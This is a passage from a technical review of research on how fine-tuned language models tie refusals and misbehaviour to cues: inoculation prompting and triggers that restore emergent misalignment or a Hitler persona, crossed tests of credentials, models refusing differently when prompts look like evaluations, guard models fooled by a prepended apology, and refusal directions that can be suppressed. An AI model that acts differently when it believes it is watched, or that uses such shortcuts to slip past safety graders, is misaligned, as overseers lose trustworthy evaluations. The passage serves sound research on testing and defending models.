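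Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. The researchers gave the model each question twice, once unchanged and once with a cue from training. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt with an instruction to answer as a Python string. For models trained on recipes that were poisonous only if the dish was fish, the cue was a mention of fish or the sea.

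| Training data | Model | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
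| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The dilution results matter most for ordinary training, because bad examples that slip into a large dataset will also be a small part of it. Models that had seen bad behaviour only in code also gave harmful advice and extreme opinions on other subjects when the prompt looked like a coding task.

The result for later training is much less alarming than Dubiński and colleagues suggest. After 10,000 helpful chats, the model gave bad answers only 0.41% of the time when the cue was present, or about once in 240 answers, so the chats had removed nearly all of the fault. The teaching result is also uncertain, since GPT-4o gave bad answers only 0.3% of the time with a similar cue.

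After inoculation prompting, a wider and stranger set of prompts triggered bad answers. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction gave bad answers when used with a system prompt to be truth-seeking. The truth-seeking prompt didn't have this effect on the original model or on a version trained on secure code.

The most extreme case used a data set of 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. After ordinary training on this data, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when there was no system prompt.

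With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models and produced a rate of 90% in others, although the models differed only in random seed. A different inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, contained the persona much better. It worked in every run, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

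Large companies' training may be less prone to this problem. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has started to use inoculation prompting for Claude, after it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's own reinforcement learning. In that training, the model learns from responses it has written itself, including its reasoning. Both features helped in smaller experiments that used an instruction to give wrong answers to trivia questions. With that instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers to 11.6% of the standard questions after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 6.3% after training on responses without reasoning and 3.1% after training on the same responses with reasoning. But training on its own responses did not help Qwen3-32B, and none of these smaller experiments used reinforcement learning.

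### What the model treats as the marker

Ordinary words may make poor markers because they already have meanings, so a developer could invent a token that has none. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did this with a 120-billion-parameter model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behaved badly in a special mode, identified by the new token, and well everywhere else. They called it a quarantine token, but the model processed it as a single new symbol rather than as the English word. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in the special mode.

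This reduced the harm when the token was absent, but related English words brought much of it back:

| Model and system prompt in the test | Risky advice | Average of six broader misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning but no documents, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| With documents, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| With documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| With documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
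| With documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" undid almost the whole benefit. "Sandbox" and "simulation" are more worrying because a real system prompt could easily contain either. None of these prompts had any such effect before the model trained on risky advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting did as well as the new token on the broader tests and better on risky advice.

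Telling a model that it was not in the special mode did not reliably switch the behaviour off. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a system prompt on three models trained with reinforcement learning. One model misbehaved on both sets of test questions. Another still gave risky advice but did better on general questions, and the third improved on both without becoming fully safe. These results are too few and too varied to show how often negation fails, but they suggest that the models responded more to the presence of the token than to the sentence around it.

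Other features of the training prompts can also become part of the marker. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model both for dangerous advice and for obeying formatting rules. Adding formatting rules to the test questions then brought back some of the harmful behaviour, even without the token.

The model's activations give a better idea of what will act as a trigger than the wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on several kinds of bad advice, again with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The smaller model then gave bad answers to general questions 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction. For each of many other system prompts t, they calculated

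a(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the list of activations just before the model answers question q, and μ is the average of such lists over the training examples. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. A high score therefore means that the prompt puts the model in a state close to the one it was in during training.

| Behaviour and model size | Rank correlation with activation similarity | Rank correlation with text similarity |
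|---|---|---|
| Bad answers, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Bad answers, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures probably arise because some prompts told the model not to use capitals. The wording of those prompts is very similar to the training instruction, "You always capitalize your responses."

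Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour, so the similarity may not be the cause. Some of their prompts, such as "You give bad advice", also ask for the fault outright and might produce it in a model with no special training. Even without knowing the cause, a developer with access to the activations could use the score to rank thousands of possible system prompts, then read answers only under the highest-scoring ones.

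### Fixed strings and paraphrases

Inoculation can also seem to work for the wrong reason. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that whatever a model learns can become tied to any fixed text in its training prompts. In tests without that text, the unwanted behaviour is then rarer, but the useful behaviour may be rarer too.

Researchers repeated seven earlier experiments with extra controls. One control replaced the inoculation instruction with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus. In most experiments this also suppressed some of what the model would otherwise have learned, though in one the habits became stronger. Another control used many paraphrases of the instruction, often thousands, so that the model could not rely on one string. This usually restored the useful behaviour, but often the unwanted behaviour too. For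 insecure code, paraphrasing removed the whole benefit of inoculation.

The results with irrelevant sentences conflict with both original papers, where unrelated instructions had little effect. Riché and Warncke used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and a single run for each result, which may explain some of the difference. Paraphrasing also does not always ruin the method, since O'Brien and colleagues used 64 paraphrases in their version of inoculation prompting and it still matched or beat the invented token. Riché and Warncke think that inoculation mostly affects the intended behaviour when it works well. Overall, it seems that some of the reported benefit comes from the fixed string, and that the share varies a lot between experiments.

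Even swapping one neutral system prompt for another between training and testing weakened emergent misalignment in several experiments. If refusals work the same way, a developer who puts the same system prompt before every refusal example should expect weaker refusals when a customer uses their own prompt.

### How far this applies to refusals

Of these markers, only the secret strings controlled refusals; the others controlled harmful behaviour, languages or capital letters. The general tendency probably applies to refusals too, because it appeared in such different behaviours. Liu and colleagues' finding that resistance to harmful prompts depended on the chat template also suggests this.

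The rates may be different for refusals. Harmful answers go against a chat model's earlier training, which may make them easier to confine to one context, while refusals of harmful requests usually agree with that training. Without its marker, a model might therefore return to its earlier cautious behavior, as the one with secret strings seems partly to have done. Someone would have to measure this directly for refusals before relying on it.

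Some developers would also consider a conditional fault clearly better than an unconditional one. Dubiński and colleagues agree that the remedies may still be worthwhile, and their figures support this. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave bad answers about 20% of the time, rising to 65% in a coding context. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, the rates were below 0.4% and 22.3%. The two coding prompts differed, but diluting the insecure code seems to have helped both with and without the cue.

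The Hitler persona is the main counterexample, because the instruction raised its rate from 31% to nearly 100%. If the persona almost never appears without the instruction, the inoculated model is worse overall only when more than about 31% of prompts contain the instruction or something equally effective. A sentence about roleplay would rarely appear that often, but a broader trigger normally would, since a coding assistant works in a coding context nearly all the time. If GPT-4o trained on the diluted data were used as a coding assistant, its real rate of bad answers could be much closer to 22.3% than to the 0.4% or less that a standard test would show.

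A conditional fault is also easier to miss. A developer would notice a 20% rate of bad answers before release, but might stop looking for a conditional fault after a clean test. The developer therefore has good reason to accept a conditional fault if they know the condition and have estimated how often it will occur, but little reason if a clean test is the only evidence.

### Choosing and testing a marker

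A hospital might want its model to refuse all dose questions from patients when the system prompt contains the marker "restricted mode". Without that marker, the model should answer a father who asks about the highest safe dose of a children's painkiller. With or without it, the model should refuse to help anyone sedate a person secretly.

The training data needs many examples without the marker, including refusals of harmful requests. Otherwise the model could learn that it need not refuse when the marker is absent. The experiments with artificial grammars suggest that even an equal split between marked and unmarked examples may not be enough when the prompt is short, so the developer should test short unmarked requests separately.

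Developers should vary the marker's wording and position, and the system prompt around it, so that the model cannot tie refusal to one exact string. Inoculation is an exception, because paraphrasing the instruction may make it less able to contain the fault. For inoculation, developers should compare a fixed instruction, a paraphrased one and an irrelevant sentence, and measure both the useful behaviour and the fault.

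Some examples should mention the marker but say it doesn't apply, such as "restricted mode is off", and show the model answering the father's question. O'Brien and colleagues found the problem with negation but did not test this remedy. It would be easy to try, and the reasoning is the same as for adding any other counterexample.

The tests should then cover near-misses that did not appear in training. For the hospital, these could include "safe mode", "limited access", a harmless system prompt that contains the word "restricted", and a prompt in the hospital's usual format without the marker. The developer should test each with both harmless and harmful requests, as in a crossed test. The developer should also repeat the tests on several training runs, because the same near-miss left some of the inoculated models unaffected and triggered others 90% of the time.

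## Testing behaviour by varying the cue and the reason separately

Suppose a company wants its security assistant to help break into a named server only if the server's owner has agreed. The company could give the assistant the same request with and without proof of the agreement. This would show whether the proof affects its refusals, but not whether the assistant responds to the agreement itself or only to a line of text that usually comes with it. A crossed test can separate the two by varying the text (the cue) and the agreement (the reason) independently.

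### Predicting the answers

The developer first states the norm precisely enough for a colleague to apply it. Here, the model should refuse to help attack a named system unless there is credible evidence that the owner agreed. Even with that evidence, it should refuse if the user plans theft or damage.

The test needs two kinds of request. In the dual-use request, the user asks for a way past a server's login page, which a hired tester and a thief would both want. In the plainly malicious request, he adds that he will sell the customers' card numbers. The credential is a line in the system prompt stating that the company has checked a signed agreement from the server's owner. It can be missing, credible or contradicted. In the contradicted version, the line is present, but the user mentions that the client ended the contract last week.

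A model that has learned the norm would help in only one of the six cells, the dual-use request with a credible credential. A model that follows the line would help in all four cells that contain it. The developer should write these predictions down before collecting responses, because it is easy to justify whatever the model did afterwards.

### Building the prompts

The developer writes each request once and then changes only the purpose and the credential. Length, tone and technical detail should stay the same. Otherwise the test will have the same problem as IatroBench, where the patient's and the doctor's versions differed in more than the credential. The request also has to make the model choose between helping and refusing. Pattison and colleagues worded their cases as "How do I..." rather than "Would this work?", because a model can answer the second question without doing either.

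The rest of the system prompt should be identical in every cell. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research questions, tried four alternative system prompts on 36 questions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in Anthropic's models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points in the other models, mostly because of a prompt that stressed safety restrictions.

With the six cells ready, the developer changes the credential itself in the dual-use requests:

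| Change | Example | Model with the norm | Model that follows the line's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | No line | Refuses | Refuses |
| Negate | "The owner has not signed an agreement" | Refuses | May help |
| Paraphrase | "We hold the owner's written consent" | Helps | May refuse |
| Contradict | The client ended the contract last week | Refuses | Helps |
| Replace | Proof that the user owns the server | Helps | Refuses |

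The developer should also try replacing the credential line with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the model still helps, it is responding to the extra text rather than to the credential. Kim and Kim's keyword experiment needed a comparison with other words for a similar reason.

### A worked example

The refusal rates below are invented. Each cell has 200 prompts, and the same 200 requests appear with each state of the credential.

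| Model | Request | No credential | Credible | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dual-use | 90% | 10% | 85% |
| A | Malicious | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| B | Dual-use | 90% | 10% | 12% |
| B | Malicious | 98% | 41% | 43% |

Model A's results are consistent with it having learned the norm, and Model B's with it having learned the shortcut. But a developer who tested only dual-use requests, with and without the credential, would find no difference between the two models.

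Each effect is a difference between two cells. For refusal rates p₁ and p₂ with n prompts each, its standard error is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n],

and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side gives a 95% confidence interval. In percentage points, the effects are:

| Effect on refusal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the credential, dual-use | 80 ± 5.9 | 80 ± 5.9 |
| Removing the credential, malicious | 2 ± 3.3 | 57 ± 7.1 |
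| Contradicting the credential, dual-use | 75 ± 6.5 | 2 ± 6.1 |
| Contradicting the credential, malicious | 2 ± 3.3 | 2 ± 9.7 |
| Adding malice, credible credential | 86 ± 5.0 | 31 ± 8.0 |

The models differ in the second and third rows. In Model A, the credential matters only where it should, and contradicting it removes nearly all of its effect. In Model B, the credential also makes the model more likely to help with theft, and contradicting it makes no detectable difference. The malicious purpose still affects Model B, but much less than it should. Model B refuses 41% of malicious requests that come with a credible credential, and it would refuse about 10% if it relied on the credential alone.

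These intervals treat the cells as separate samples, but the same requests appear in each, so the developer can get more precision by counting how many responses changed. Model B refused 20 dual-use requests with the credible credential and 24 with the contradicted one. If it switched from helping to refusing on six requests and from refusing to helping on two, the interval around the 2-point effect shrinks from ±6.1 to ±2.8.

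The intervals can also be far too narrow if the 200 requests are 20 scenarios with ten wordings each, because responses to the same scenario will resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36 independent ones, and the interval around a single 10% rate grows from about ±4 to ±10 points. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) collected 840 responses from one model on 20 items, and a single item produced 29 of the 48 harmful answers. Adding scenarios would help more than adding wordings.

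### What the two patterns leave open

Model A might still be using a second cue. Every contradicted prompt mentions a contract that has ended, and every malicious prompt mentions selling card numbers. A model that helps whenever the credential line is present and neither phrase appears would produce almost the same results. The developer could test for this by using the phrases harmlessly, for example by having the user mention that the client ended its contract with a cleaning firm. Some malicious requests should also describe the theft without any alarming words. Even then, the result would cover only the format tested, because features of the format, such as a tool interface, can also be cues.

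Research on whether models can recognise a test has already faced a hidden cue of this kind. Test prompts often have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary users write freely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore varied a prompt's purpose and its format independently. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used this design on open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, had seemed able to recognise tests but had mostly been recognising the format. They classified nearly all prompts in benchmark format as tests, whether they were test prompts or ordinary requests.

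Another possible explanation for Model B's pattern is that it failed to connect the ended contract with the credential. That would be a failure of comprehension rather than a rule of ignoring contradictions. The developer can test this by asking it separately whether the authorisation is still valid. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *OpenSafeIntent* on ambiguous requests that models had answered unsafely. They showed each model the request again, without its answer, and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. Some models mostly chose the unrestricted answer, so they had apparently missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often recognised that it should hold something back, although it had not done so. The first failure calls for training on recognising the reason, and the second for training on acting on it.

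However, a failure to understand the request poorly explains Model B's results in the malicious row. The user says outright that he will sell the card numbers, and Model B refuses 98% of those requests when the credential is absent.

### Tests that vary intent or context

Uppaal and colleagues' benchmark is close to a crossed test. It contains 115 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous one. A language model wrote the prompts, another checked that the versions matched, and four people reviewed them.

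The matched versions matter because an average can hide inconsistency. A model that gives safe responses to 80% of each kind of prompt could be safe on all three versions of anywhere from 40% to 80% of the tasks, depending on how much its failures overlap. Uppaal and colleagues found that models with similar average safety could differ substantially in how often they were safe on all three versions. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so it is only useful alongside their measure of helpfulness.

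The paraphrases change the wording but keep the request the same. On average across 20 models, all five wordings got safe responses in 53% of cases, and all five got unsafe responses in 21%. In the other 25%, some wordings got safe responses and others got unsafe ones. The 25% probably overstates the effect of wording, since many of the models sampled their answers randomly and the automatic grader made mistakes. The benchmark isolates the reason better than the cue. A benign version has to describe a benign purpose, so reassuring words and a good reason still tend to appear together.

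*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) varies the context rather than the request. It is based on contextual integrity, a theory on which the same flow of information can be proper or improper depending on who is involved and on what terms. Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for the benchmark lists 450 queries, each with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination. Collecting judgements this way is a good way to fill in the predictions when the developer's own view might be controversial.

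Context had a large effect on people's judgements. The models often disagreed with those judgements. Commercial models did so particularly in the safe contexts, which suggests that they gave too little weight to the reassuring information. But the released results record only whether a model judged a query to be safe, and a model could judge the context correctly and still refuse.

A framing can also have too much influence. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models for fallacious arguments about 80 claims. When the prompt presented the task as coaching, no model refused more than 0.6% of the time. Some other framings led to nearly total refusal of personal attacks on the same target. Average refusal rates varied much less across claims, from 19.3% to 30.3%. This looks like a shortcut, but coaching may be a legitimate reason to write a bad argument. Telling the two apart would require a further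 test in which the coach's other remarks reveal that he plans to publish the attack.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, varied harm and alarming wording separately in a pre-registered test. Refusals depended more on harm than on wording, although alarming wording did lead models to refuse some harmless requests.

### Signs of a test as a cue

Prompts in a crossed test may look like a test to the model, which may change how often it refuses. Jonnalagadda (2026), in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, studied this effect in three sets of experiments with 32,170 responses. One set used prompts that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had labelled as evaluations or as ordinary use. All six models refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points, and the difference remained statistically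 significant in five of them after correction for multiple comparisons.

This does not show that the models refused because they recognised a test. Nobody assigned the labels at random, and evaluation prompts may ask about more dangerous things. Jonnalagadda acknowledges this. A crossed test should separate the two explanations by varying the test cues and the danger of the request independently.

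Adding a statement that the conversation is an evaluation gives better evidence of cause, because the request stays the same. On prompts about safety and alignment, the statement raised refusals by 5.4 points in Qwen3 and lowered them by 6.7 points in Claude Opus 4.7. The other four models showed no clear change. Averaging all six would have hidden both effects. Jonnalagadda also tested the statement's three claims separately: that this was an evaluation, that safety researchers would review it, and that they would compare it with behaviour in ordinary use. No single claim had a detectable effect, so removing the most obvious phrase from a test prompt may not remove the effect.

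One of his results is a warning about small samples. In a first experiment, Qwen3's change in refusals seemed to depend on whether its written reasoning mentioned a test, with an effect of 22 points. In a preregistered repeat on new prompts, he found an effect of −2 points.

Burnat and Davidson come closer to showing that training attaches refusal to such a cue. They described the same requests as part of a safety evaluation, as messages from a live user or as standalone requests, and changed nothing else. They tested OLMo-3-7B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. That training raised refusals by 33.6 points under the evaluation description, 18.6 under the live-user description and 21.8 under the standalone description. Before this training, the model refused less under the evaluation description than under the live-user one. Afterwards, it refused slightly more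 under the evaluation description and gave harmful answers about half as often (3.6% versus 7.1%).

This is a pilot with only 20 items, and the training changed many things at once. Burnat and Davidson estimate that they would need 884 items to reliably measure the difference in refusals between the evaluation and live descriptions. Still, the uneven rise is what one would expect if the model had learned to refuse partly in response to signs of a test.

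If prompts that look like a test change the refusal rate by the same amount in every cell, the differences in the worked example are unaffected, but the rates themselves are not, so Model A's 96% might be lower with real users. The effect may also vary between cells, particularly when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. A developer should therefore write the prompts in the style of real requests and repeat some of the cells with an explicit mention of testing.

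### Refusals trained only in English

The language of a request is a cue with no bearing on whether to refuse. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested it with RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests and refusals in 12 European languages. They started from two Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed, and trained them to refuse again using different sets of languages. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer was:

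| Training data | English | Slovak | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 72.1% | 73.3% |
| English only | 0.05% | 13.5% | 19.8% |
| Six widely used languages | 0.4% | 5.8% | 11.1% |
| All 12 languages | 0% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Training in English cut harmful answers in Slovenian by almost three quarters. But someone who tested the model only in English would have thought the problem was solved. The model understood Slovenian well enough to give harmful answers, so a lack of comprehension does not fully explain why some remained.

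The set with all 12 languages had 12 times as many examples as the English set, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data. The requests in different languages are also not translations of each other, so comparisons across languages (along a row) are less reliable than comparisons within one language (down a column).

The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, is an exception. After English-only training, it gave harmful answers to an average of 2.5% of requests across the 12 languages, slightly better than the 3.5% after training on all of them. Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that English-only training made this model much less likely to reply in the language of the request, with drops of nearly 40% for Slovak and Slovenian. Perhaps it learned to switch to English as part of refusing. The larger model nearly always replied in the user's language, so its refusals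 could not have depended on switching to English.

The safety test varies the cue (language) but not the reason to refuse (harm), because all its requests are harmful. A full crossed test would add harmless requests in every language. Without them, a low rate of harmful answers in Slovenian could be partly due to the model refusing too much in that language.

### Graders that use shortcuts

Evaluators often use another language model, a list of phrases or a guard model (a classifier that companies use to screen prompts and responses for harm) to decide whether each response is a refusal. All three methods can also rely on shortcuts.

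Feng, Zang and colleagues found such a shortcut in guard models (*When Refusal Looks Safe*, August 2026). WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on it could learn that any response with refusal language is safe, whatever else the response contains.

To test this, they put "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" in front of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. Without the added sentence, WildGuard-7B, which was trained on this data, caught 67% of the 282 harmful responses. Adding it changed the verdict to harmless on 38% of the 282, more than half of those the model had caught. Three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris", together changed the verdict on only 0.7%. The words "fulfill your request" alone had no effect and "I cannot" changed the verdict on 4.6%, so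 the model was responding to a more or less complete refusal and not to single words.

More varied training data probably helps. Two guard models trained on data that included explanations, warnings and offers of other help were barely more sensitive to a refusal sentence than to a control sentence. They differ from WildGuard in other ways too, so the data may not be the only cause.

Guards that screen prompts have a similar problem with keywords. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that the strongest signs of a safe prompt in WildGuard's training data were the question mark and words such as "What", "How" and "can". When they added up to 100 words of this kind to 683 harmful prompts, WildGuard wrongly accepted 20 of them and another guard, NemoGuard, accepted 135. These prompts are unrealistic, but if the malicious requests in a crossed test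 are commands and the harmless ones are questions, a guard could appear to judge purpose when it is partly relying on grammar.

Reducing the influence of keywords involved a trade-off. At the strongest setting for words associated with harm, the share of WildGuard's warnings that were correct rose from 69% to 75%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 94% to 86%. Those words help identify harmful prompts, and the guard had no better signal to use instead.

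Phrase matching is an even cruder way to count refusals. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests under four added framings, which made 140 comparisons with the original wording. Phrase matching detected one significant effect, while a language model that read the same responses detected 21. For example, when the prompt stressed that the situation was real, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 12.2% as judged by the language model, but only from 17.9% to 17.3% as measured by phrase matching.

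Phrase matching can identify refusals if a model uses stock wording. For OLMo-3-Instruct, Burnat and Davidson found that simple rules matched a language model's judgments about refusal in 97.5% of cases. The rules were useless for the version without assistant training, which wrote long and varied responses.

This kind of error could reverse the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose Model B reacts to a contradicted credential by writing "I can't verify your authorisation" and then explains how to get past the login page. It really refuses 12% of the dual-use requests in that cell. If 83% of its helpful answers contain the phrase, phrase matching will report a refusal rate of

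0.12 + 0.88 × 0.83 ≈ 0.85.

That is the 85% of Model A, so in the dual-use row a model that ignores contradictions would appear to have the norm.

### Checking the grader

The grader should not see the cue. If it reads that the user has a credential, it may judge the same answer more leniently, and that bias will look like an effect of the cue on the model being tested. Burnat and Davidson removed the description of the situation before passing the request and response to their grader. In the security example, the grader only has to decide whether the response gives a usable way past the login page, which it can do without seeing the credential. Pattison and colleagues hid the name of the model but told their grader what was wrong with each rule. That may be one reason their grader judged that answers engaged with the defect more often than human reviewers did.

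The judging model's prompt should also leave out what depends on its verdict. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three language models that high safety scores would lead to wider deployment of the model they were judging. They mostly became more lenient, by up to 9.8 percentage points.

The developer can then edit some responses and check whether the grader's verdict depends on their substance. The grader should not classify a harmful answer as a refusal because a refusal sentence was added, or a real refusal as help because the apology was deleted. Feng and colleagues' control sentences are worth copying, because a grader may change its verdict after any insertion.

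People should also label a sample from every cell, since an average over all cells can hide a bias in one of them. Uppaal and colleagues compared their grader with four people on a harm scale from 0 to 3. Its average error was 0.38, about the same as one person's difference from the others (0.36). On ambiguous requests, however, its error was 0.78, compared with 0.56 for a person, and it scored harm 0.71 points too low on average. Their figures for unsafe answers to these requests are therefore probably too low.

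The human-labelled sample has to be large enough to estimate the grader's error rate in each cell. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) checked two graders against human labels on 100 request-response pairs and found moderate to high agreement on most features. That sample is reasonable for an overall check, but spreading it over six cells leaves about 17 pairs in each, so an error rate of 10% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. With 50 pairs per cell, the uncertainty falls to about 8 points.

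A second grader from another company is easy to add, and RefusalBench sensibly bars graders from judging models made by the same company. Disagreement between graders may reflect different grading criteria. When Burnat and Davidson repeated their grading with Llama Guard, agreement between the two graders beyond chance was close to zero for four of the six models, and most of the differences between model families disappeared. Their first grader had judged whether the response helped with the harmful task, which is what a crossed test of refusals needs to measure, while Llama Guard judged whether the text contained unsafe material.

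If the human labels reveal errors, the developer can correct the measured rate in each cell. Let a be the share of real refusals that the grader counts as refusals and b the share of helpful answers that it wrongly counts as refusals. Then

true rate = (measured rate − b) / (a − b).

For Model B's contradicted cell, with a = 1 and b = 0.83, this gives (0.85 − 0.83) / 0.17 ≈ 0.12, which is correct. But dividing by 0.17 makes any sampling error in the measured rate about six times as large. It is better to replace a grader that bad and grade the responses again.

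## Looking inside the model for what a refusal responds to

A crossed test shows which requests a model refuses, but not always why. A model that refuses a harmless question about blowing up a balloon may have misclassified it as harmful, or it may represent the question as harmless and refuse anyway because of the wording. Someone with access to the model's weights can look for this difference in its activations.

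### Estimating a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one average from another. They run the model on a set P of harmful prompts and a set N of harmless ones, record the activations h(x) at one layer and one token of each prompt x, and compute

r = (1/|P|) Σ_{x in P} h(x) − (1/|N|) Σ_{x in N} h(x).

A new prompt's score is s(x) = h(x) · r / ‖r‖, which measures how far its activations lie along r. If new harmful prompts score higher than new harmless ones, information about harm is readable at that point in the model.

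The direction includes every average difference between the two sets. Suppose harm adds a vector u to the activations and an alarming word adds a vector v. If the word appears in 98% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, the direction is r = u + 0.96v, so the word alone can give a prompt a high score. If the word appears in half of each set, as in a crossed test, the contributions of v cancel and r = u. A correlation between wording and harm probably explains why Wang and colleagues' activation classifiers still classified most prompts as harmful after GPT-4o had replaced the harmful content.

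A score that predicts harm or refusal shows only a correlation. To test for causation, researchers change the activations, for example by adding αr while the model processes a harmless prompt, and check whether the model now refuses. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the same direction for both the score and the intervention. It takes the score as evidence that harm can be read from the activations, and the intervention as evidence that the direction affects refusal.

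A classifier's high accuracy alone proves very little about what a refusal responds to. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied political censorship in nine open models. Classifiers identified politically sensitive prompts from the activations with 100% accuracy, but control classifiers, including some trained on shuffled labels, also reached 100%. When there are few prompts and each has thousands of activation values, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. Frank recommends testing classifiers on whole categories they never saw in training.

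### One direction that influences refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction. They then kept the direction that affected refusals most cleanly on a separate set of prompts.

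Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing the direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. A single direction therefore strongly influences refusal, at least in these models.

The experiment shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not whether harm itself or something that often accompanies it normally activates the direction. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from four safety datasets and their harmless ones from Alpaca, so the two sets differed in topic and phrasing as well as harm.

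The term "refusal direction" also covers directions computed from two different comparisons. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, compares refused prompts with answered ones. If a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, the two comparisons give the same result, and researchers cannot tell whether the direction represents harm or refusal. To separate the two, they need harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

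### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used those mistakes in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers that close the user's turn. They chose these tokens because models often stopped refusing when the closing markers were missing, which fits the template gap that Liu and colleagues measured.

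At the last token of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it went on to answer resembled those of other harmful requests. By the last token of the prompt, they resembled those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the earlier token and refused harmful requests at the later one. So the earlier token seems to carry information about harm, and the later one about whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later token may also represent harm, which the model has misjudged by then.

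They therefore estimated a harm direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. The two were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so this test could not show that the two directions do different things.

Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion test to check whether the harm and refusal directions change the model's judgement or only its wording. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model answered "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They concluded that the harm direction changes the model's judgement and that the refusal direction mostly produces the words of a refusal.

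A reader of their online summary objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. If the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it may not control refusal in the usual sense. The researchers replied that the direction promotes words that express refusal, and that the context determines which ones appear. They expected a mixture of refusals and answers if the prompt did not limit the model to the two options.

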